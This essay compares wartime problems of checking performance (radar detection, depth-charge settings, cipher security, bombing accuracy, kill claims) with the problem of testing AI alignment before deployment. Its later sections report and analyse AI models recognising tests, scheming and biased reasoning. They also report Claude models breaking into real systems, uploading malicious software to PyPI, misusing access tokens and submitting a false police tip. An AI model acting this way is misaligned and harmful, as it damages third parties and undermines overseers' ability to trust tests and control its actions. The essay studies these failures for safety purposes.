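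The full mathematics came after the war. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. They worked out the best way to decide, and the receiver that would do it, for several practical cases. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception, and John Swets and David Green developed it into a general theory of how people detect faint sights and sounds. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* traces the idea back to wartime radar experts and credits Swets with applying it to medical diagnosis.

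These researchers plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, a graph called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. An operator who reports echoes more readily moves along the curve, getting more hits but also more false alarms. A better radar gives a higher curve. If engineers improved the set in the example so that an echo averaged 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would give 84% hits with only 2.3% false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 1 on the old set would also give 84% hits, so the hit rate alone would not show whether the radar had improved.

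### Operators who stopped noticing

An operator's performance could also decline during a single flight. Crews searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines had to watch a radar screen for hours. They were well trained and plainly wanted to succeed, but according to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*, they missed more and more echoes as the watch went on.

Nobody on the aircraft could have listed those misses, because the log had no entry for a U-boat that the operator overlooked. A blank page could mean either that the sea was empty or that the operator had stopped paying attention. The Royal Air Force (RAF) could compare how often crews found something early and late in a watch, but this would show only that something was wrong.

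The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His purpose, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, was to find the best length of shift for airborne radar operators. Mackworth replaced the radar with a task in which he controlled every signal. In his Clock Test, a volunteer sat alone for two hours and watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer took a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key.

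The volunteers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Most of the decline therefore came early, which was a reason to keep watches short. Mackworth could count the misses only because he had decided in advance when each double step would come.

The test was an imperfect stand-in for real radar work. A double step was easy to see for anyone watching, whereas a U-boat's echo could be lost among reflections from the waves. Double steps were also far more common than U-boats. Someone who sees a signal every two or three minutes might stay more alert than someone who sees none all day, or might tire in a different way.

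Misses alone also do not show why an operator's performance has declined, so false alarms have to be counted too. In the earlier example of two normal curves with the threshold at 1, the hit rate could fall from 84% to 73% for at least two reasons. The operator might see less clearly, so that the curves are only 1.6 standard deviations apart instead of 2, and false alarms stay at 16%. Or the operator might see as well as ever but be more reluctant to report, so that the threshold rises to about 1.4 and false alarms fall to 8%. Rest might cure the first problem, while the second might need only a reminder that false alarms do little harm.

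Engineers later tried to automate the job of watching radar screens. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes the search for automatic detection in the 1950s, when the United States was planning a chain of radars across Arctic Alaska and Canada to warn of bombers. An automatic alarm avoids the problem of operator boredom, but its designers still have to choose how strong a signal must be to trigger it.

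### From detection to attack

Finding a U-boat was of limited use if the attack failed. Baxter writes that Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that patrolled the sea, was credited with only one U-boat kill before 1942. Its operational research section studied records of real attacks to find out why so few succeeded and whether crews could do better with the equipment they had.

The main weapon was the depth charge, a bomb that water pressure sets off at a chosen depth. British crews set it to 100 feet, on the assumption that a U-boat's lookouts would usually see the aircraft coming and the boat would have dived by the time the charge went off. A charge that exploded so deep could not hurt a U-boat still at the surface.

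One solution was a bigger charge, but no aircraft could carry a useful number of charges large enough to be lethal at 100 feet. Lancaster University reports that the scientists found the force of the explosion fell off roughly with the square of the distance, which made the lethal radius hard to increase. HistoryNet, describing the American version of the same problem, puts that radius at only about 20 feet. Under the square rule, extending it fivefold to 100 feet would take something like 25 times as much explosive.

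The scientists proposed a shallower setting instead, because a crew could aim accurately only at a U-boat they could see or had just seen. A boat that had gone deep had also had time to move away, so the crew was guessing where it was. This argument did not require most U-boats to be near the surface.

The old deep setting suited the typical U-boat, but crews could hardly ever hit a boat at that depth. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in 100 attacks 60 U-boats have gone deep and 40 are at or near the surface. Crews get a charge close enough to a deep boat 2% of the time and to a shallow one 20% of the time. Even if every deep boat is at exactly the depth set on the fuse, crews would sink about one U-boat with the deep setting and eight with the shallow one.

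HistoryNet reports that in the American case, scientists had the depth-charge setting cut from 75 feet to 25, and air attacks immediately became five times as lethal. The Germans concluded that the Americans had a new explosive.

The fivefold figure deserves some suspicion because other things changed during these years. The Allies introduced depth charges filled with Torpex, a new explosive more powerful than TNT, and Baxter gives them much of the credit for Coastal Command's improvement. Crews were also gaining experience and getting better radar. Comparing attacks before and after the change in setting cannot separate these effects, and no commander would have kept half his crews on the old setting to provide a fair test. The number of kills was also uncertain. Crews rarely knew what had happened underwater, so analysts relied on official assessments of each attack and looked for differences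 across many attacks.

The geometry is better evidence for the new setting than the kill figures are. A depth charge with a lethal radius of 20 feet will not sink a boat on the surface if it explodes at 75 feet, however the official assessors scored the attack. The records were still needed to show how often crews caught U-boats on the surface. It is reasonable to believe that the new setting helped a great deal, even if no one measured by how much.

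This feedback was slower and less certain than a radar trial's, though still better than the feedback on anti-aircraft gunners' claims or the accuracy of night bombing. A radar engineer could know within hours whether a modification worked. An operational researcher had to wait until crews had made enough attacks to compare, and some of the U-boats that escaped in the meantime went on to sink ships. The wait was bearable because hundreds of crews were doing roughly the same thing, so the scientists could pool their results.

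The scientists had to decide for themselves which questions to investigate using the records. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led much of Britain's operational research, observed that in most of the important cases the researchers, not the military staff, had found the vital problem. A book review published by the Naval Submarine League suggests that the researchers also identified the depth-charge problem themselves. Not every commander welcomed this initiative. When Blackett and his colleague E. J. Williams recommended sending bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, Air Marshal John Slessor opposed them, and he later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts".

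## Wartime work whose success was hard to check

Some people doing technical work in the war had no sign of success as clear as a readable message or a radar echo. Cipher security staff, crews bombing Germany at night and gunners firing at aircraft over the sea all overestimated how well they were doing.

### Trusting one's own cipher

A codebreaker who reads a message has shown that the cipher can fail, but the cipher's designer has to support a much broader claim. Shannon wrote that designers must be sure that "no method whatever will break the system easily", not just that the standard attacks fail. He added that many ciphers had been designed to resist every known method and then failed when codebreakers invented a new one. He compared the contest to a game in which the designer chooses a cipher and the codebreaker, who knows the choice, picks a method. The designer's score is the work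 that the best method requires, even if the designer has never thought of that method.

A huge number of keys can give designers false confidence. Shannon imagined a machine that tried a million keys a second, which would need millions of millions of years to break a cipher with 26! keys. But a codebreaker who can rule out half of the remaining keys with each test needs only about 88 tests. Shannon thought most ciphers were weak because a codebreaker could find the key piece by piece like this, as Bletchley did with the bombe.

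German cryptographers had good evidence from the first months of the war that Enigma was insecure. Meyer recounts in *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that in late 1939 they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers. They also noticed that two mathematics students had been drawing exceptionally large salaries. Polish prisoners admitted that their country had read Enigma, but the interrogators never learned how, because the officers they questioned were too senior to know the details and the mathematicians who did know had escaped.

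The Germans re-examined the machine and found a real weakness. Operators enciphered the starting position of each message twice, which in special cases could expose the key. The investigators doubted that the Poles had exploited this, because it would have taken a special machine or a long job on punched-card equipment. They changed the procedure in early 1940 and stopped worrying. The change did not stop the bombe, which relied on guessed text. The Germans had also concluded in studies that the plugboard would withstand any attack their own experts knew of, a standard Shannon warned against.

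The evidence from the war at sea in 1943 was more alarming. For part of August, Allied forces turned up at every rendezvous the U-boats had arranged. That same month, the agent German military intelligence considered its best in Washington reported that the Allies were currently reading orders to U-boats. The naval staff left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason. It conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time that year, but concluded that they could have done so only with captured or betrayed keys. After the Allies sank a tanker at another rendezvous in March 1944, the navy gave each U-boat its own settings.

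Meyer argues that precautions like this made the Allied codebreakers' work much harder. By 1944 the German forces were acting as though they knew Enigma was unsafe, forbidding users to send secret information over it. Yet they kept looking for a traitor or a stolen key list, and they never lost confidence in Tunny, which Bletchley was also reading. After the war, senior German cryptographers still believed that nobody could break Enigma.

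Turing's factor principle helps explain how capable people could keep reaching the wrong answer. The loss of a U-boat is about as likely if the enemy has good radar or a spy as if he can solve the cipher, so it barely changes the odds between those theories. The Allies tried to keep the losses ambiguous by sending aircraft to "discover" U-boats before attacking them. An investigator who began by thinking the cipher nearly impossible to solve would therefore end up suspecting something else. Radar could not explain the Polish decrypts, but the Germans attributed those to operators' mistakes before the war.

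### Naval Cypher No. 3

The Allies were slow to recognise the same problem in one of their own systems. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, Britain introduced Naval Cypher No. 3 for transatlantic communication in June 1941, and the German navy's codebreakers read it throughout 1942, reaching 80% of the messages by December. New British precautions then shut them out until February 1943, when they regained access and sometimes read orders to convoys ten or twenty hours before the ships carried them out.

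A clerk using the cypher replaced words and phrases with groups from a code book, then disguised the groups with figures from a table. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, part of a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, reports that the Germans had obtained copies of the code book. They could then usually read part of a message once they had three messages that used the same stretch of the table.

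OP-20-G's Atlantic Section, which read U-boat messages, began to suspect a leak in February 1943. On the night of the 18th, U-boat command moved two lines of boats and formed a third, all within half an hour. The third line met convoy ON 166 two days later, and the section warned its superiors on the 26th.

*Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* describes a more suspicious case in March. On the 13th, the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn due east at a certain point. Shortly after noon on the 14th, U-boat command told a group of boats to expect a convoy heading north-east. Less than seven hours later, it sent them at high speed to a new area to find a convoy heading east, although no U-boat had yet reported seeing one.

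Even this did not amount to proof. The Germans also learned about convoys from agents, aircraft, prisoners and the ships' own radio transmissions. To rule these out, the Atlantic Section needed a German message containing details that could have come from only one Allied message. In May it decrypted one, and after several days it found the match in a report from the escort of convoy HX 237:

| | Allied report | German message to U-boats |
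|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:30 GMT on 6 May | The same moment, in German time |
| Position | 43°56′N, 48°27′W | 43°57′N, 48°25′W |
| Speed | 9.5 knots | 9.3 knots |
| Course | 131 degrees (south-east) | Uncertain, "apparently eastward" |

The positions differ slightly because the Germans gave them as squares on a map grid, and the table lists the middle of the square. The Allies replaced the cypher on 10 June, two years after its introduction. GCCS's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942* (1943), a British list from later that month, includes a message sent as early as July 1942, so the leak lasted at least eleven months.

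Much of the delay had little to do with codebreaking. The Atlantic Section did not receive the orders that changed convoys' routes, and at first it had no access to the files that contained them. British and American communications were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how often a message had gone out, or in which ciphers. Officials were also reluctant to make a complicated and expensive change without proof. In the radar operator's terms, they set a high threshold for raising the alarm, and merchant crews bore the risk of a miss. The Germans needed five to seven months to make good progress against a new code book, so replacing the old one on suspicion in February, if another had been ready, would probably have protected convoys through the spring.

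The Allies could prove that the Germans were reading their messages only because they could read German messages too and the Germans were careless. German instructions required staff to paraphrase any intelligence from deciphered messages and never to mention its source. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* concludes that if the Germans had followed these rules more carefully, the Atlantic Section might never have proved the leak. The Germans could not check Enigma's security in the same way because they never broke the main Allied cipher machines.

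According to an NSA history, German success against the major British naval systems peaked in 1940, fell in 1941, peaked again in 1942 and ended in June 1943. The history attributes the falls to improvements in British ciphers. British cipher staff could have learned a great deal from this record, but only the Germans could have compiled it at the time. The replacement cipher was not perfect. The Atlantic Section confirmed two more leaks, in October and November 1943, although the Naval Historical Society of Australia writes that the new cipher finally made British signals secure.

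### Where the bombs fell

At night, a bomber crew had to find a blacked-out target and then report where it had dropped its bombs. If the crew mistook one town for another, it could see the bombs explode, fly home and honestly report a successful attack, and nobody on the ground would correct the mistake. Slessor later called what the RAF knew about the effects of its bombing "travellers' tales", according to a lecture by the historian Richard Overy printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 55* (2013).

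Cameras made a better check possible. Bomber Command had 13 suitable cameras in December 1940 and 75 by March 1941. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare the crews' claims with about 650 photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941.

Butt's report, which began to circulate on 18 August, examined aircraft that the RAF had credited with attacking their targets. Only about one in three had come within five miles of them. The proportion was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers almost 80 square miles.

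Overy gives the overall figure as one in five, because he counts all the bombers sent out, including those whose crews never claimed to have attacked. He also thinks historians have trusted the report too much. Crews were still learning to release the flare and work the shutter by hand, and had to do so at the most dangerous moment of the flight, so some photographs would have missed the place where the bombs burst. The sample also covered only about a tenth of the flights.

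These criticisms are fair, but they do not vindicate the crews' claims. An aircraft flying at 180 miles an hour covers three miles a minute, so a direct hit would look like a five-mile miss only if the crew took the photograph more than a minute and a half late. The sample size was not a serious problem either. If the 650 photographs had been independent and typical, the figure of one in three would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Photographs from the same raid share weather and a target, so the true margin was wider, but not nearly wide enough to make most of the claims correct. A more serious concern is that the aircraft with cameras may not have been typical. Bomber Command's new operational research unit reduced this concern in October, when it surveyed three months of raids and estimated that only 15% of bombs fell within five miles.

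The crews' mistaken view of their accuracy persisted for about fifteen months after Britain began bombing Germany in May 1940, although the Air Ministry had found large errors in April and June 1941. Once enough aircraft carried cameras, analysts needed only a few weeks to expose the problem.

Overy argues that the RAF decided to switch from bombing particular factories and railways to bombing whole urban areas before Butt reported his findings, mainly by studying the German bombing of Britain. A directive of 9 July 1941 told Bomber Command to spend about three quarters of its effort on heavy attacks against working-class and industrial districts. Historians often say instead that Butt's findings led to the switch.

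The policy depended partly on the belief that bombing would break German workers' morale, which was much harder to test. A photograph showing that a bomber had reached Hamburg could not establish how the raid had affected anyone's willingness to work. The best available evidence suggested that morale would hold. The German bombing had reduced Britain's economic potential by only about 5%, and surveys in heavily bombed parts of Lancashire and Scotland showed people returning to work within days. Air Ministry officials replied, with almost no intelligence to support them, that Germans would not stand up to bombing as well as the British had.

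### Kills without wreckage

Anti-aircraft gunners had a simple measure of performance, the number of rounds fired per aircraft brought down. An official despatch in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record, used it to describe how quickly the heavy guns improved at night in early 1941. Coastal guns seemed to do better than inland guns by this measure, which suggested that the inland crews should copy the coastal crews.

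Blackett traced the figures back to the original reports. According to EE World, he found that the difference came from how kills were reported. Searchers could look for wreckage on land but could not confirm a kill over water, so many of the coastal claims were guesses.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that coastal and inland gun crews each fire 100,000 rounds, shoot down five aircraft and claim ten. Inland, searchers find five wrecks and the army rejects the other five claims, so the crews appear to need 20,000 rounds per aircraft. On the coast, nobody can check the claims, so all ten stand and the crews appear to need only 10,000. The coastal crews therefore look twice as effective as the inland crews, although they are equally good.

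Once Blackett knew how the army had compiled the two sets of figures, he could see, without recovering any aircraft from the sea, that they measured different things. This gave him reason to distrust the comparison, but he still did not know how many aircraft the coastal guns had really hit.

In *Anti-Aircraft Guns*, a Press Association report of January 1941, a senior army source insisted that the guns destroyed many aircraft that nobody claimed, which would make the count too low. The same source argued that the number of aircraft shot down was the wrong test, because guns also succeed when they drive bombers away from their targets. That is a reasonable point, but this kind of success is also hard to check, because a bomber that turns back leaves no wreckage and its crew may have turned back for some other reason.

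Fighter pilots' claims went uncorrected for much longer. Dowding, who led Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, defended them in a despatch printed in The Gazette. He wrote that intelligence officers had questioned the pilots individually and that the totals included only kills recorded as certain. He acknowledged that two pilots might unknowingly claim the same aircraft, but argued that some aircraft listed as damaged must have crashed on the way home. He expected these errors to cancel out and thought the totals were "perhaps not far out".

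Hansard's *Battle of Britain enemy losses* reproduces a comparison with German records that the government published in 1947. From 10 July to 7 August 1940, the RAF estimated that 188 German aircraft had been destroyed, and the true number was 192. From 8 to 23 August, when the fighting was much heavier, it estimated 755, but the true number was 430. Adding the 127 aircraft the Germans recorded as damaged brings the total to only 557. Dowding's errors had cancelled out in the first period but not in the second, and nobody could have known this from the claims alone.

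### Showing that no attack exists

A new measurement corrected the bombing claims because a camera could record the missing fact, the aircraft's position. Wreckage corrected the claims for inland guns. The fighter claims could not be fully corrected until after the war because they depended on facts the enemy held. Cipher security was harder still to check because codebreakers in Berlin and at Bletchley tried to hide whether they were reading the other side's messages, and the other side had no instrument that could detect it.

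A cipher's designers could ask their own experts to attack it, as the Germans did with Enigma. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security if the experts were likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose the designers think the cipher is as likely as not to have a serious weakness. If the experts would find such a weakness 80% of the time, their failure lowers its probability from 50% to 17%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. The designers can perhaps estimate that success rate for familiar kinds of attack, but not for kinds that nobody has invented yet.

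Shannon suggested two ways to do better. The designer could describe the methods of attack in terms general enough to cover any a codebreaker might use, and then build a cipher that resists them all. Or the designer could show that breaking the cipher would require solving some other problem already known to be laborious. The second method is an improvement if many people have worked on the other problem for a long time. But unless someone proves that the problem has no easy solution, the argument still rests on people having failed to find one. It also covers only the cipher's design, so it would not have protected Naval Cypher No. 3 from the capture of its code book, or Enigma from operators who sent the same phrases every day.

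A claim that an AI system is safe can have the same form. If it means that no input or situation will lead the system to do serious harm, one counterexample refutes it, while passed tests support it only as far as they would have exposed a fault. Like a codebreaker, someone trying to get around a model's safeguards may know within minutes that an attempt has worked. The developer who has to vouch for the safeguards, like the cipher's designer, has no similarly quick way to confirm that they are sound.

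For many faults, an AI developer, unlike a cipher's designer, needs to know only that they are rare, and can estimate how rare by sampling, much as Butt did with photographs. The stronger claim, that a fault never occurs, is necessary when someone or something is searching for the exception. The enemy does this with a cipher. A person who wants to misuse an AI system could do the same, as could the system itself, if it has aims that its developers did not intend and can recognise a test. A cipher's designer also knows exactly what a failure would be, because the enemy would have to recover the message or the key. People can disagree about whether an AI system's action was harmful at all, so some failures are hard to recognise even when the action is fully visible.

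Almost all the wartime success stories in codebreaking come from the attacking side. German cryptographers had complete access to Enigma's design, yet for more than five years they failed to establish that it could be broken, which Bletchley's codebreakers confirmed every time they read a message. The defenders also had a harder task, since they had to rule out every method of attack while the attackers needed only one that worked, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of feedback. Still, it suggests that Bletchley's recruits are a better guide to how quickly newcomers could learn to find faults in AI systems than to how quickly they could learn to show that none remain.

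## Whether alignment can be tested before deployment

An AI developer, like a cipher designer, has to vouch for a system before it is deployed. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that no test available at that point can settle whether a powerful system is safe, and that careful researchers could approve a dangerous one in good faith.

### From proxies to a verdict

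In one hypothetical scenario, a developer uses each generation of AI agents to help study the next. Before the developer releases a new agent, its researchers estimate the probability that the agent is not *scheming*. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and the estimate is called an *overall safety assessment*. It should be calibrated, so if researchers give several hundred systems a 1% risk of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should scheme.

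*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early assessment of whether Anthropic's deployed Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It puts the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Nobody can check this estimate the way a weather forecaster checks her calibration, by counting how often it rained after a forecast of 30%, because that would require records of many releases, including some that led to catastrophe.

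Assessing alignment before deployment has to rest on proxies, and researchers have no experiment that tests their judgement of what each proxy implies. They must also combine many results into one verdict. Because those results share methods and assumptions, they can all be wrong together, and the developer may then release a misaligned system believing it is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues worry here about a developer that has failed to align the next system but thinks it has succeeded. They distinguish this failure from two others. AI agents might sabotage the research, or researchers might never find a way to align the next system. In the second case, the developer at least knows that it has failed.

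They also doubt that more research would automatically expose the error. Scientists correct one another well in physics, where they can test most hypotheses, and less well in psychology, where firm tests are harder to find. They write that at a given moment most published alignment research could be right, or most of it could be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which. That is plausible for conclusions about future systems but too pessimistic for the experiments themselves, which other people can repeat.

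### Ten tests and one assumption

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of ten tests has a one in ten chance of missing it. If the tests miss independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning shows what drives its behaviour, and that this assumption is false one time in ten. Every test finds the fault unless the assumption is false, in which case they all miss it. Each test alone still misses one time in ten, and running all ten together does not lower that rate.

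In Turing's units, a pass on one of these tests gives ten decibans of evidence against the fault, provided that a sound model always passes. Ten independent passes give 100 decibans, but ten passes that share the assumption give only ten in total, the same as one. Someone who started at even odds would end with a 1 in 11 chance of the fault, and passing a hundred more tests of the same sort would not change that figure. Passing a single test that did not use the assumption, and that also missed the fault one time in ten, would lower it to 1 in 101.

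Even if the tests also have independent errors, the chance that all ten miss is still at least the chance that the assumption is false.

The letters of a deciphered message come closer to being independent tests of the key, so a codebreaker's evidence accumulates much faster.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Researchers can allow for a shared assumption once they notice it, but past results may not reveal it. If the assumption held for every earlier model, the tests' errors on those models would have looked independent, but the assumption can still fail for a new model. For example, several papers might reasonably have left out the possibility that a model could manipulate its own training. If a later model learned to do so, those papers would all fail at once.

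Checking that each pair of tests is independent does not show that all the tests are independent together. Suppose that tests A and B each miss half the time, independently, and that test C misses whenever A and B agree. Any two of the three are independent, yet all three miss together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by relying on a few key papers, but then the verdict would depend on who chose the papers.

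### The first critical try

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", by which he means the first try with a system intelligent enough that a misaligned version would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. One of his examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked.

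He does not mean the first AI system or the first failure, and he grants that people can learn many things from weaker systems. He does not think alignment is impossible in principle, and expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would even count it as success if a powerful system did its job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

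He is pessimistic because he doubts that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to more capable ones. Developers can train a system only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, but the training must then work in conditions where they are not. Some problems may not appear until a system is highly capable, or may return after developers have suppressed them. He gives the example of a system that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. If that problem emerges midway through the sequence of problems, about half will emerge after it. A system can seriously consider overpowering its developers only once it expects to succeed, so a laboratory test can only weakly imitate that choice. A rapid gain in ability might also break many safeguards at once.

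He adds that human approval does not reliably show whether a system is aligned, because a sufficiently capable system could raise its score by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it. He also thinks waiting would not solve the problem, because he expects several other developers to reach the dangerous level within about two years of the first.

Bowkis and colleagues need to assume much less than this. Their argument holds if one over-optimistic verdict could do grave harm before anyone corrects it. Yudkowsky's argument also requires a fairly sharp line between systems whose failures people survive and systems whose failures they do not, with too few of the lessons learned before the line still applying after it. If ability grows in small steps, developers will get many attempts just short of the line, on systems much like the first one beyond it. Yudkowsky answers that a small increase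 in ability could produce a large change in behaviour, since a system with hidden aims has reason to behave well until it can win. The disagreement is therefore about whether systems will have such aims and whether their developers could detect them beforehand.

### Alignment work that does get feedback

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the feedback available. His 2025 essay on automating alignment research helped inspire the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. He classifies research by the tools available for evaluating it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it, and reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods do much to evaluate. Einstein's theory of relativity does not qualify, even though it was an enormous conceptual advance, because physicists could evaluate it with mathematics and observation.

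On this view, much of alignment research is ordinary science. A researcher who thinks that a training method makes models more honest in unfamiliar situations can train a model that way and test it in such situations. Another can prove a theorem and have others check the proof. Carlsmith compares such work with biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good results from bad. Companies will also want AI that does those sciences well, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

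He thinks this ordinary part may be enough to reach an important intermediate goal, an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people and that people can trust to do it. He is cautiously optimistic that getting there will not require major conceptual advances with untestable predictions. That AI could then help with the rest.

He qualifies his optimism by noting that some alignment research looks more like philosophy or futurism, where people have a worse track record, and that scheming would make everything harder. He also expects superintelligent systems to be more likely to scheme than today's systems, and better at corrupting the evidence from behavioural tests and from tools that examine a model's internal activity.

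Events in the summer of 2026 support part of his case. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models' written reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation, and the company at first took this at face value. It then reran the models from chosen points in the record with edited evidence. As the signs that the internet was real grew stronger, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, mentioned possible harm more often in its reasoning but barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By 9 September, Anthropic had withdrawn its first interpretation and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue.

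Experiments changed the researchers' answer to the fuzzy-sounding question of what a model "really" takes to be true in six weeks. But the researchers were explaining something they already knew had happened. An assessment before release has to show that no serious fault remains, which is as hard to confirm as the security of a cipher.

### Failures that people survive

A second reply builds on Yudkowsky's concession that people can learn from weaker systems. Companies already release imperfect models that do things nobody intended, and people survive and can study the results. Each release therefore tests the safety assessment made before it.

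Ordinary use can also expose faults too rare for a laboratory to find. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass them all by luck about one time in twenty. Over a million similar tasks, the same rate would produce about 3,000 failures, and anyone looking for them would soon see one.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described failures of this kind on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of several. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on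 the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

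The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

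The harm was small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the message as spam and that it was never forwarded to the police. But Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police about nine days later. The department, which had not known about the tip, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

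Deployment gives a developer quick feedback only if the developer reads the records. The full text of the tip was in the website's records, but nobody who could have recognised it as a failure had looked there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

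The whole record also doesn't settle how to describe the failure. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change this view. The police objected that an AI system had presented something it made up as coming from a person with knowledge of a homicide. Both descriptions fit the facts, and they suggest different fixes.

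The summer's break-ins were more serious. Anthropic searched for them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, but it missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. In the worst case, an outside partner had set Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a piece of secret data, told it that it had no internet access and left the connection open by mistake. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

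Anthropic writes that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. AISI later ran a similar exercise on the same model with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Even a thousand tests without a failure would limit the failure rate only for situations like the ones tested.

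The company learned from these failures, as the reply predicts. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It asked outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access. After the October cases, it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Its newest models also do better on tests modelled on the break-ins. But not all of that improvement can be credited to the incidents, because Anthropic says biased reasoning had been falling across its models before it began to track the problem closely.

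So the reply holds for failures that leave a record and that their victims can recover from. It is less reassuring for those victims, who had not agreed to take part in the trial. It helps with a first critical try only if the systems that fail in survivable ways resemble the one whose failure would not be survivable.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect a test may behave differently during it than in deployment. That would weaken almost every proxy for alignment that relies on observing behavior.

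Anthropic met this problem with Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, Anthropic withheld the full results of three sets of scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The card explains, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often said it was in an evaluation. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised evaluations when it didn't say so, and did not trust its behaviour in these scenarios as a guide to real emergencies.

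Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also reasoned about whether it was in a test. Upstox reports that the suspicion had a "moderate effect", generally making the model more compliant. Anthropic replied that better tests, tools for inspecting the model and real behaviour in pilot deployments were still revealing the important problems. Anthropic did not yet know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The incident shows that the company had not yet learned everything it could from "real model behaviour", but it does not prove the reply wrong. The early version differed from the released one, and the incident went unnoticed because nobody had searched for it, whether or not the model could recognise tests.

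A test can lose nearly all its value if the model recognises it. Suppose a faulty model recognises a test four times in five and then behaves perfectly, and the test exposes the fault nine times in ten when the model doesn't recognise it. The test then catches the fault only 18% of the time, so a pass provides less than one deciban of evidence that the model is sound. Repeating the test will not help if the model can recognise every version by the same clue. Anthropic mentions one such clue, messages supposedly from people that read as though an AI had written them.

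A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 break-in as a simulation, its models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they described the setting, or the people in it, as fake in their reasoning, which was at least partly correct. The same action might come from a model that would never do it to a real company, or from one that calls everything a simulation when that is convenient, and the simulation cannot easily distinguish the two. The real incident could, because Mythos 5 still called the internet simulated in its reasoning when it was real. Researchers got that evidence only because somebody had left a connection open.

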